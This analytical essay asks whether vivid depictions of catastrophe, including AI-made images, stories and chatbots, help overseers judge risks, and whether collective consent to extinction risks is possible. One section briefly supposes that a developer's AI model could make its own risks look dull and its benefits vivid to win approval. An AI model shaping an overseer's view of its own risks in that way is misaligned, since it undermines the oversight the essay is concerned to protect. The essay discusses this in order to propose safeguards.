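One experiment tested whether a disease seems less likely when it is hard to imagine. Students read about a disease and imagined having it. Some were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made the disease seem more likely, while trying to imagine the obscure ones made it seem less likely.

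Schwarz, a psychologist, describes a similar effect in memory. People asked to recall many things they do that raise their risk of harm find it harder than people asked to recall only a few. They then conclude that their risk is lower, even though they have listed more reasons to think it is higher.

These results suggest that Anders's exercises could backfire. An overseer who tries to picture human extinction and fails may take her failure as a sign that it won't happen. Asking her to list twenty ways a technology could go wrong might also reassure her, if she gets stuck after four. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was judging an extinction risk. A film would at least spare her the difficulty of picturing the extinction herself.

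### Detail makes a story convincing and less probable

A film has to show a particular catastrophe, with a cause, a place and a sequence of events. Each detail makes the story less probable, because two things can't both happen more often than one of them does:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a technology causes a global catastrophe. If 40% of that chance comes from laboratory accidents, the chance of a catastrophe that starts with an accident is 0.4%. If half of those catastrophes would also involve a government cover-up, the chance of a catastrophe with both is 0.2%. A screenwriter who adds both details improves the story but makes it one-fifth as likely as a catastrophe of any kind.

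People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, a mistake that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call the conjunction fallacy. In April 1982, they asked one group of Canadian students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

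Experts made the same mistake at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July. The study there had 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47% chance, more than three times as high, that Russia would invade Poland and that the break would follow.

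At least one group in each pair must have been wrong, but the higher estimate may have been the better one. Perhaps the students who considered only the flood forgot that an earthquake could cause one, and the extra detail reminded the others of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

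The fallacy can also make a technology look too safe. A developer's plan is a story in which one sensible step follows another, while failure can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a plan has ten steps and each independently has a 95% chance of going well, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes wrong. An overseer who hears only the plan may think its chance of success is much higher than 60%.

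People make this error much less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When other students were asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made the error. Among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, 11% did. An overseer who has just watched a film about a catastrophe could likewise estimate how many of 1,000 similar projects would end in any catastrophe, and how many would end in the one she saw.

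### A nuclear war on television

The American network ABC tested Anders's remedy on an unusually large scale when it broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The film depicts a nuclear attack on the United States and the lives of its survivors in Kansas. About 100 million people watched.

Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons expected the film to win people over, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes a group called the Day Before, which planned public meetings to release "the power trapped behind people's psychic numbing". *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the federal emergency agency increased its staffing in case the film caused mass distress. Some viewers were very upset, but the telephone hotlines for them received few calls.

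The film did little to change people's views on policy. A George Washington University poll found the same level of support for a freeze before and after the film. Overpeck also mentions a poll in which people who had seen it were more supportive of President Ronald Reagan's nuclear policies and thought nuclear war less likely. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed, but support for Reagan unexpectedly rose.

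Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the pollsters had been asking the wrong questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking about much more than policy. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more and had changed their estimates of its probability. They thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and were less keen to survive one. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it, but more of them intended to act against it, especially those who had watched.

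Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity around the film. Other news may have contributed, since West Germany's parliament voted to accept new American missiles two days after the broadcast.

One of the changes, the lower estimates of survival, looks like an improvement in accuracy. Two years earlier, a Defense Department official had said that everyone would survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Anyone who had believed him was nearer the truth after lowering their estimate. But a survey that records only whether estimates fell can't show how many people went from too hopeful to about right and how many went from about right to too gloomy.

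In a smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert and colleagues (1985) tested 63 students before and after they watched, and found them more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. Students who hadn't watched became more favourable to nuclear warfare over the same period, which is hard to explain and makes the comparison difficult to trust.

### What Reagan made of it

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David more than a month before the public did. In his diary for 10 October 1983 he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He didn't know whether the film would help the anti-nuclear movement. He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

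Historians disagree about how much *The Day After* influenced Reagan's policy. Craig (2023), in an article of the same name, connects the film with "Reagan's Reversal", the president's later turn towards a more conciliatory policy, and thinks the film made the world safer for a time. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan said in public that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". He went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe and wanted faster research into a defence against Soviet missiles.

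Policy did change later, but the film is only one possible cause. In early November 1983, after Reagan had seen the film and before the public had, the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Learning of that would have given Reagan a better reason to be careful than any film could.

Reagan is still the best-documented example of an overseer who watched the catastrophe he had the power to cause. The film seems to have affected him as Anders would have wanted, by making him feel something about a war he had previously discussed as policy. But the feeling supported the policy he already had. Freeze campaigners who watched the same film concluded that there should be fewer missiles, while Reagan concluded that America needed a strong deterrent to prevent such a war.

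The film couldn't settle this disagreement because it showed what a nuclear war would do, not which policy would make one less likely. Pictures are badly suited to answering the second question. Saffron O'Neill (2017) explains in *Engaging with climate change imagery* that a text can state that one thing causes another, while a series of images can only imply it, and viewers may draw a different conclusion from the one intended.

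### A flood in a headset

Virtual reality is more immersive than television, and people have started to use it to prepare the public for disasters. PreventionWeb's *VR for flood risk communication* (2026) describes a French project that uses virtual floods to make rare events easier to picture.

In *After the virtual flood*, Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2022) tested the idea on 108 people in Amsterdam. In virtual reality, each participant stacked sandbags outside a house and watched from its living room as floodwater carried rubbish bins down the street. They then used a flashlight to look around the neighbours' unprotected house, which was dark and flooded. On average, participants rated their sense of being present at 6.1 out of 7.

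After experiencing a virtual flood, participants played a game in which they owned a house for 25 years, with a 1% chance of a flood each year, and could pay to reduce the damage. The chance of at least one flood over the 25 years was about 22%. Of these participants, 14% spent nothing, compared with 25% of 276 people who played the game without the virtual flood.

Participants also rated a flood at their real home as more likely than they had before, by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. They expected deeper water and more damage, but their worry about flooding didn't change. Anders would have predicted the reverse, because the experience was meant to affect their feelings and gave them no new information about the chance of a flood in their street.

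The flood may not explain all of the higher spending. The comparison group played at home and never wore a headset, so visiting a laboratory or the novelty of virtual reality could explain part of it. Four weeks later, 78 of the participants played again. Their spending had fallen slightly, though not significantly, and was no longer significantly higher than the comparison group's. They also hadn't protected their real homes any better.

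However, 44% of the participants found the virtual flood milder than they had expected, and they spent less in the game than the others. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and warn against making too much of it. Still, a depiction could plausibly reassure people who had imagined something worse. An overseer with a vague dread of civilization collapsing might feel better after watching a film in which a likeable family survives it.

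It is also unclear whether the participants judged the risk any better. Mol and colleagues wanted to raise people's perception of the risk because many people treat a rare flood as impossible, and for those people a higher estimate is probably an improvement. They had official maps of how deep the water could get where participants lived, so they could have tested whether people in deep-flooding areas raised their estimates more than people in shallow ones. But they planned to test only whether the estimates went up.

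### Frightening pictures of the climate

The usual worry about frightening pictures of climate change is that they make people give up. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Frightening images were good at getting people's attention but generally poor at getting them to engage with the problem.

Davidson and Kemp, in *Climate catastrophe*, think the worry that frightening messages backfire is exaggerated. They cite a 2015 meta-analysis which found that such messages usually change people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and found no circumstances in which they backfired, though they accept that an earlier meta-analysis was less favourable. In their view, people become fatalistic when they are told that catastrophe is inevitable, not when they are told that it is possible and they can still prevent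 it.

The evidence fits that distinction fairly well, and so does the reaction to *The Day After*. The film showed no way to prevent the war, and viewers felt less confident afterward that they could do anything about it.

Both sides of this debate argue about whether fear gets people to act, not whether it makes their judgments more accurate. That is the right question for a campaigner who already knows what people should do, but an overseer is still trying to decide. If a vivid depiction made her refuse every application, it would be a great success by the campaigner's measure, even if half of the applications were safe.

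### How often anyone measured accuracy

Mol and colleagues mention one study that did measure accuracy. Fiore and others reported in 2009 that people who explored a simulated forest fire had more accurate beliefs about the risk than people who got the information in a more ordinary form. The table lists this study alongside the others.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Which effect this was |
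|---|---|---|
| Carroll | Predictions about an election and a football team | Likelihood |
| Sherman and colleagues | Perceived chance of catching a disease | Likelihood |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Probability estimates with and without added detail | Likelihood, and whether the estimates were consistent |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | How much nuclear war was on people's minds, its probability, and the chance of surviving it | Closeness (roughly), likelihood and badness |
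| Crossen and colleagues | Views on weapons and nuclear war | None directly |
| Steyaert and colleagues | Attitudes to nuclear weapons | Badness (roughly) |
| Mol and colleagues | Perceived probability, expected damage, worry and spending | Likelihood and badness |
| O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole | Attention and engagement | Closeness (roughly) |
| Fiore and others | Whether beliefs about forest fires matched the facts | Tracking real differences |

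Only one of the nine studies measured the effect that matters most for consent, which is whether vivid depictions make people's judgments more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman's study comes closest among the other eight because it tested whether people's estimates were consistent. Contradictory estimates can't all be accurate, though consistent ones can still be wrong.

Fiore's result is encouraging because it shows that a depiction can teach people something about a risk. A simulation of a forest fire can show how wind and dry wood affect its spread. Researchers can check that simulation against real fires, but nobody can check a simulation of human extinction this way. If its makers have misunderstood the danger, people who explore it will learn the same mistake, and a more immersive simulation may make them more confident in it.

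Researchers could still test whether a depiction makes people more or less sensitive to probability. They could tell some people that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and others that it is 0.01%, and show half of each group a film. If the two figures produced very different decisions without the film and similar ones with it, the film would have made people worse at judging the risk. Sunstein's arsenic experiment came close to this test, but it used written descriptions instead of a film, and its result was inconclusive.

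### Forecasts, warnings and stories

Davidson and Kemp divide depictions of climate catastrophe into foresight, which estimates how likely the worst outcomes are; agitation, which tries to get people to act; and fiction, which explores what a changed world might be like. Some of the confusion about depictions comes from expecting one kind to serve the purpose of another. *The Day After* was fiction that campaigners used as agitation, and it didn't estimate the chance of war.

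Foresight is the only one of the three meant to produce accurate probabilities, but its record is poor where the stakes are highest. Davidson and Kemp report that a team of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, put the chance that climate change causes human extinction at about 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300. Such forecasters do well on narrow questions about the coming year, but there is no strong evidence that they beat random guessing over decades. Nobody knows whether they can tell a 0.1% risk from one a thousand times smaller, 0.0001%.

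Models can also leave out important possibilities. Davidson and Kemp point out that the most widely used economic model of climate change can't produce a permanent economic collapse, however hot the world gets, because it assumes that workers keep getting more productive and all have jobs. An overseer who relied on it would never see that outcome. A novelist can write about outcomes that a model's assumptions rule out. Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* combines a heatwave that kills millions of people in India with eco-terrorism, autonomous weapons and attempts to cool the planet, and Davidson and Kemp think modellers could learn from this kind of story.

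Fiction can make an overseer aware of outcomes missing from her list. It can also remind her how much she is still missing. Davidson and Kemp cite the critic Fredric Jameson, who thought science fiction mainly shows how unable people are to imagine the future, since writers keep rearranging familiar wars and dictatorships. A reader who notices this may become more modest about what she understands, which is useful before signing an approval.

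Agitation is the riskiest of the three for an overseer, because its makers choose pictures for their effect on her. Davidson and Kemp also warn that talk of emergency can encourage governments to take repressive measures. A true warning may still help by getting her to look at a danger she had been ignoring, as long as she then estimates its size in some other way.

She could partly protect herself by writing down her estimate of the risk before she watches anything. If her estimate is higher afterwards, she should be able to name what she learned, such as a route to disaster she hadn't considered or a safeguard that could fail. If she can only point to how real it looked, she should return to her first estimate.

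## Does AI-made visualization help or mislead those who decide?

AI systems can write a disaster story around one person's job and family, add a flood to a photograph of her street, or discuss a risk with her for as long as she likes, whereas a film shows every viewer the same catastrophe. They are fast and cheap enough that an overseer could have a depiction made for each application she has to decide.

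### Writing oneself into a disaster

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that helps people write stories about their own lives under a different policy. A participant first fills in a form about her circumstances. A large language model then writes an opening for her story, predicts how the change would affect her, and combines the two into a plot. She sees only the opening and continues it herself. Whenever she pauses, the program suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

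Two experiments tested the program, with hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the US government had cut training grants for specialists. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's day. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same issue, and the other used the same program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

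The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| What the program changed | Compared with | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

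If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average co-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the people who read the expert's story. A difference of 0.90 means she felt closer to it than about 82% of the people who wrote about something else.

The effect on closeness is consistent but partly built into the task. One question was whether participants could clearly imagine how science cuts might affect them personally, and the co-writers had just spent six minutes imagining that. The stories in the science experiment also differed in subject, which may explain some of the difference. The expert's story was about a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer, while the co-writers wrote about delayed care. The satellite comparison is fairer because both groups considered an attack.

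Attitudes changed much less consistently. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Participants who knew little about science funding changed their attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. An overseer knows her field better than most of these participants knew science funding, which might protect her. But she may have no settled view about an unprecedented catastrophe, so a story could influence her as much as the satellite story influenced the public.

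Neither experiment's main measures included how likely people thought the event was. The experiments show that the program made a risk feel closer and sometimes increased support for doing something about it, but not whether anyone judged the risk more accurately. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured the effects immediately after the writing, so nobody knows how long they last.

### What the person and the program each wrote

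Across the two experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of the program's 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%. The accepted suggestions mostly supplied the setting and the chain of events. In the satellite stories, their typical words included "street" and "kitchen", while participants' own typical words included "worried" and "panic". Ashkinaze and colleagues had told the program not to describe thoughts or feelings, because users in early trials objected when it completed "I was..." with an emotion they didn't feel.

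People who accepted more of the program's text were no more influenced by it than those who accepted less. This counts against the worry that the program simply wrote people's opinions for them. But the researchers still chose the scenario, and a person can write every word about a disaster herself without asking whether it would happen.

Some participants learned facts from the exercise. While writing about an evening without satellites, many noticed for the first time how much they relied on them, for example to pay by card or phone. An overseer could benefit similarly if a story led her to a consequence missing from her list. A plain list of services that depend on satellites might have taught participants the same thing, though they might have read it less attentively.

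Details made the stories vivid but gave people something to dispute. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait ranked second among both the things participants praised and the things they complained about. Some doubted that anyone with a serious illness would wait so long, and others accepted the wait but doubted that science cuts would cause it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

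These doubts are reasonable, because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but they can also mislead. Rejecting the figure of 14 months is not by itself a reason to reject the claim that cutting training grants leads to longer waits. Likewise, an overseer might wrongly dismiss a whole danger because one detail in a depiction of the catastrophe seems silly.

A personal story may also be the wrong kind for an overseer. Some participants said they focused on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. An official who writes about her own life after a disaster learns about one fairly comfortable person, when her decision affects millions. It would be better for the program to write about several people she might otherwise forget, such as a patient on dialysis or a farmer who cannot buy fuel. People in those positions should check the stories, because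 the program can get lives wrong, as it did when it included a call to one participant's aunt, who had died.

### Painting a flood on a house

AI-made images have a longer record than AI-written stories. *ClimateGAN* (Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that adds floods to street photographs. One part, the Masker, marks where floodwater would plausibly go, and another, the Painter, fills that area with water that reflects the sky and the buildings. Few pairs of photographs show the same street before and after a flood, so the team also trained the Masker on a virtual town that they had flooded with about a metre of water.

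The public could use the system on a website called This Climate Does Not Exist. According to Tousignant, in *This Climate Does Not Exist*, visitors could enter any address on Google Street View, and the team hoped the pictures would provoke emotion and lead to action. The name was meant to show that the pictures were not real, but one person who tried an early version described the experience as "facing the hard truth virtually".

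ClimateGAN's picture of a person's flooded street does not show how likely that street is to flood. The Masker works from the photograph and not from a forecast, so it can flood a house on a hill as readily as one beside a river. Schmidt and colleagues also could not make it show a chosen depth of water. They evaluated the pictures by asking people which of two images looked more like an actual flood. ClimateGAN did very well on this test, but the test did not measure whether the flood shown was likely to happen.

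Two years earlier, in *Visualizing the Consequences of Climate Change Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019), the team had planned to include the risk by having a climate model determine whether each address would be flooded in 2050. A picture made that way would tell people about the flood risk on their own street.

The political scientist Erick Lachapelle, who worked on the website, has tested such pictures on 1,616 people in Canada and 2,565 in the United States. According to a seminar abstract from Policy Commons, people who saw an AI-made image of their own home flooded expected more harm from flooding and climate change. They also became more willing to act, and some of the effects lasted more than three weeks. The effect of the virtual flood in Amsterdam seems to have faded sooner. But people whose homes are safe from floods may be wrong to expect more harm from flooding.

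### When people suspect the picture

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans and finds that realistic AI images can also provoke resistance. The images made people more fearful, sad and guilty, but also made them feel pressured. In the first two experiments, these reactions roughly cancelled out, and realistic images did not make people significantly more willing to accept sacrifices such as higher fuel taxes.

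In the third experiment, some participants saw only a written appeal and others saw the same appeal with a realistic AI image. Willingness to make sacrifices, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on where people thought the image came from:

| What participants saw | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 |
| Image they took for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Image with a label saying AI made it | 4.6 |
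| Unlabelled image they suspected was AI-made | 4.3 |

Bünzli and Eppler conclude that undisclosed AI images can backfire. This may be right, but they could not randomly assign people to be suspicious. People who distrust climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect a fake, and would have been less willing to make sacrifices anyway. The figure for labelled images is better evidence because the researchers decided who saw the label. That figure was not significantly lower than the one for text alone.

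Lower trust in a labelled image is a problem for a campaigner but partly healthy for an overseer, because an AI-generated picture is not evidence that anything happened. Without a label, many people will not notice that an image is AI-generated. The images in the experiment looked slightly artificial, but 148 participants still took them for photographs.

A depiction can also change how likely a future seems without giving any new evidence about it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some parents read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters with the same content, written as if from a stranger in 2050 or from their own child as an adult.

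Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to charity. Letters from the parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger. Compared with the report, the letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's.

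Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned the analysis of likelihood. They counted only people who had opened both scenarios, which left 659 parents in the report group and 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If different kinds of people gave up on the letters than on the report, that could explain some of the result. Still, the result is a reason for caution about showing an overseer moving stories of success and failure side by side and expecting them to balance out.

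### Talking to a chatbot

An overseer can ask a chatbot about what a picture leaves out, such as how a disaster would begin, which safeguards would have to fail and what critics think of the estimate. The chatbot could also suggest outcomes that she and her advisers had not thought of, which she could then investigate.

Conversation also makes AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the minds of nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a message it had written, and one with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

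In these experiments, chatbots gained less than one percentage point of persuasion from tailoring arguments to each person, the method many people worry about. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, changing opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be persuasive. With this instruction, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes, so that is more than one claim every 22 seconds, too fast for anyone to check.

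Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. An overseer who prides herself on listening only to evidence can still be misled, because the most persuasive approach they tried was to give people a stream of apparent evidence. These models had instructions to persuade, and a chatbot with instructions to inform might be much more accurate. That difference is reassuring if the overseer, or someone she trusts, writes the instructions.

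Even a chatbot designed to inform people may not work better than simpler tools. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports that a personalized chatbot was no better than a web search at improving people's understanding of how much different climate actions matter. This study was a better test than most because it measured whether people could tell large effects from small ones.

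Such conversations would suit medicine. A hospital could have a chatbot explain an operation in the patient's own language, at any hour, and answer the same question repeatedly without hurrying her. The chatbot could then ask her to explain the operation back, as Bair recommends, and go over whatever she missed. It could also check that she can draw conclusions from the facts as well as recall them.

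A chatbot could also make patients more likely to sign a consent form without improving their consent. If a hospital earns money from an operation, it might prefer a chatbot that dwells on the benefits. A transcript would at least let a reviewer see what the chatbot told the patient, which is rarely possible with a spoken conversation. The doctor should still read the transcript and speak to the patient before the operation, because the doctor is still responsible for helping her decide.

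The comparison with overseers is limited because a reviewer can check what a chatbot tells a surgical patient against records of thousands of earlier operations, but no such records exist for an unprecedented catastrophe.

### False precision

A flood forecast might give a likely depth of between 20 and 80 centimetres, but a picture has to show the water at one level. A viewer who sees water at the third step of her porch may remember that long after she has forgotten the range.

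According to Carrier Management (2024), one team's AI-made satellite images looked realistic but showed floods on high ground where flooding should not be possible. The team then combined the image generator with a physical model of storms and water, and the new pictures of Houston matched the model's forecast pixel by pixel. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers create AI tool capable of generating realistic satellite images* reports that the combination made fewer errors than the image generator alone. FloodGen, a project for New York City, aims to show predicted flooding in street photographs, partly to help local governments.

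This is a good remedy for floods, although a picture that matches the forecast is still wrong if the forecast is wrong. The makers could reduce that problem by showing a low, a middle and a high waterline, each with its probability. The remedy isn't available for a loss of control over AI, because nobody has a tested model of how one would unfold. Any picture of it gives precise details about things nobody knows, so its makers should label it as an illustration.

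### Who chooses the future on the screen

An overseer who sees one catastrophe in detail may neglect the others. AI could reduce this problem by producing fifty scenarios for little more effort than one, but the fifty may resemble each other. Saffron O'Neill and colleagues tested five image generators on climate news in *How does GenAI see climate change?* and warn that such tools may reinforce stereotyped and inaccurate pictures. An overseer who asks for fifty AI disasters might similarly receive fifty robot armies and still overlook other kinds of disaster.

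Whoever selects the scenario can also influence the decision without saying anything false. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 815 participants neutral articles about AI that differed only in whether they described AI systems in human terms, for instance as thinking. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. To check whether one session of reading could change opinions at all, the researchers had a separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and this group's opinions changed substantially.

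An official who controls an overseer's reading list may therefore have more influence than one who improves the writing. The study doesn't show whether the people who read about catastrophes formed more accurate views, because nobody knows the correct answers to questions like whether humans will lose control of AI.

One solution is to have supporters and opponents of an application each choose some of the scenarios. A more neutral one is to draw scenarios at random, weighted by their probability. If an overseer thinks a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a fair set of 100 simulated futures would show her one catastrophe and 99 futures without one, rather than the catastrophe alone. Nobody would commission 100 films for this purpose, but AI makes it feasible to produce 100 simulations. She would still need an estimate of the probability before the draw, so the simulations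 could not supply it.

### When the developer supplies the picture

Suppose an AI company wants approval for a new model and offers to have the model show the overseer what could go wrong. The company profits if she says yes, and it decides how to train and instruct the model. It could disclose every known risk in writing and still have the model make the risks look dull and the benefits vivid. As in the experiment by Finucane and colleagues, the benefits might then make the technology seem safer, and the overseer might understand the risks less well than if she had only read the disclosure.

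The overseer wants to know whether the model has faults that testers have missed, but any such faults may also affect the model's account of its own risks. Even an honest company could not avoid this problem.

The company may argue that it knows the model best, which would justify asking its staff for facts and test results, but not letting them decide what the visualization shows. The overseer could have an independent body choose the scenarios, depict them with a different AI system and publish the instructions it gave that system. A rival company's system would not share all of the first model's faults, but the rival may gain if the application fails. Comparing depictions from both systems would at least show the overseer where they disagree.

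Ashkinaze and colleagues note a similar danger in their own program. Whoever runs it controls the scenario and how strongly the suggestions steer the writer, and could use that control to make an invented risk feel personal. They think writing the story oneself offers only partial protection.

### A test for a visualization tool

Before relying on a visualization tool, an overseer should know whether it helps people tell serious risks from minor ones. Researchers could test this with four invented technologies. Two would have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and two a 1% chance. In each pair, one disaster would kill 10,000 people and the other a million.

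Officials would rate how strongly each risk counts against approval, from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half would read the facts in plain writing, and the other half would get the same facts plus the tool's depiction. The ratings in the table are invented to show two possible results.

| Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Writing only | Misleading tool | Useful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
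| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 45 | 65 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 55 | 75 | 80 |

The misleading tool raises every rating by 20 points. Officials who use it are more worried, but the gap between the mildest and the most serious risk is still 15 points, so they are no better at telling the risks apart. The useful tool widens the gap to 60 points by raising the ratings of the two deadlier technologies and lowering the other two. A campaigner who measured only average concern would prefer the misleading tool, because its average is 67.5 and the useful tool's is 50.

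Researchers should also check how much officials disagree about the same case. A simple measure is:

separation = (average rating of the worse risk − average rating of the milder risk) ÷ standard deviation of ratings for the same risk

If the gap grows from 15 to 30 points but the standard deviation grows from 15 to 40, the separation falls from 1 to 0.75. The average ratings for the two cases are then further apart, but a single official's rating is a less reliable guide to which case she saw.

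Officials can pass the test without judging risks by expected deaths. One may think a 0.1% chance of a million deaths is much worse than a 1% chance of 10,000, and another may think it only slightly worse. But they should agree that a higher chance of the same disaster is worse, and that more deaths at the same probability are worse. Each official should rate each of the four cases on a different day, since people rank risks more easily when they see them side by side.

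One study comes close to this design, and its result is discouraging. *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* (2022) tested how American homeowners reacted to a picture of a burning house. The picture reduced their interest in information about the risk as the actual danger to their property rose. The average reaction alone would not have shown this.

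A tool might also fail by making minor risks seem closer to serious ones. In the As-If Machine experiments, the program mostly affected people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had little to do with them, so it narrowed the differences between participants. If a tool did the same to an official's ratings of different technologies, it would raise the ratings of minor risks most. This is only a guess, because each participant in those experiments considered a single risk.

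If a visualization tool passed a test with invented technologies, that would show it helps officials use the probabilities and death tolls they are given. The test would not show whether the tool depicts real technologies correctly. A tool that failed might still help an overseer, who could look through its scenarios for consequences she had missed and then rate the risk from the written figures.

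## Can a government or a public consent on everyone's behalf?

An official could judge a risk perfectly and still have no right to accept it for other people. According to premise 1 of the main argument, a grave risk needs valid consent from the people who will bear it, or from someone entitled to decide for them. A surgeon usually knows whom to ask, but a company whose product might kill everyone would need consent from eight billion people or from someone with the authority to give it for them.

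### Giving everyone a veto

In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent doesn't carry over from medicine to large engineering projects. Häggström presents the central problem as a dilemma. Large projects will stop if everyone they affect can veto them, but without a veto people aren't giving informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

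Even a very popular project would fail if everyone affected had a veto. Suppose a dam affects 10,000 people, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Some people with no real objection might also refuse, hoping the builder would pay them to agree.

Hansson also points out that often nobody can say exactly whom a project will affect, so nobody knows whom to ask. Requests for consent tend to come late, when the developer has a finished plan and the public can only accept or reject it. Hansson wants people to take part early enough to help develop alternatives.

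Another philosopher, Jukka Varelius, defends a form of collective consent. He would keep the veto for some decisions and otherwise weight each person's say by what she has at stake. For a new power line, a family that would lose its house would count for more than a family whose view would get slightly worse. This is a sensible way to decide about power lines, but a risk of extinction puts everybody's life at stake. If that is enough for a veto, everyone has one; otherwise everyone has roughly the same say, and the rule gives much the same result as an ordinary vote.

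A defender of premise 1 could accept the veto, since the premise covers only grave risks. Häggström worries that universal vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich, but very little of that progress came with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Nobody thinks the taxi driver may jump the bridge because three of the four people in the car voted for it, and it isn't obvious why a majority of eight billion people would have any more right to risk everyone's lives.

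But at least one person in eight billion will always say no, so in practice this veto is a ban on extinction risks. Some people would welcome that, but it would make asking for consent pointless, because the answer would already be known.

### Who says yes to nuclear waste

Philosophers had a similar argument about burying nuclear waste. *Burying Uncertainty* (Shrader-Frechette, 1993) examines a US plan to store waste permanently underground at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The waste would stay dangerous for more than 10,000 years, and about 80% of Nevadans opposed the plan.

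She points out that people become less willing to accept dangerous jobs and facilities as their education and income rise. So those best able to give free and informed consent mostly refuse, while those who accept often know little about the danger or badly need the money.

Under the law at the time, Nevada could receive millions of dollars a year for hosting the store only if it gave up its right to veto the project. The nuclear industry also planned a $9 million advertising campaign to persuade Nevadans. Shrader-Frechette thinks agreement under these conditions would hardly be voluntary. Her claim may be too strong where the advertising is concerned, since voters hear one-sided advertising before every election. Her objection to the payments is stronger, because people who kept the veto also had to pay for their own scientific studies and lawsuits.

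Officials sometimes try to avoid asking for consent by arguing that people have already accepted similar risks. Wong calls this implied consent in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, which is about a technology that would affect everyone and that nobody could opt out of. To infer consent from other choices, experts need an objective measure of risk and must assume that people's values stay the same across situations, and they end up deciding for everyone.

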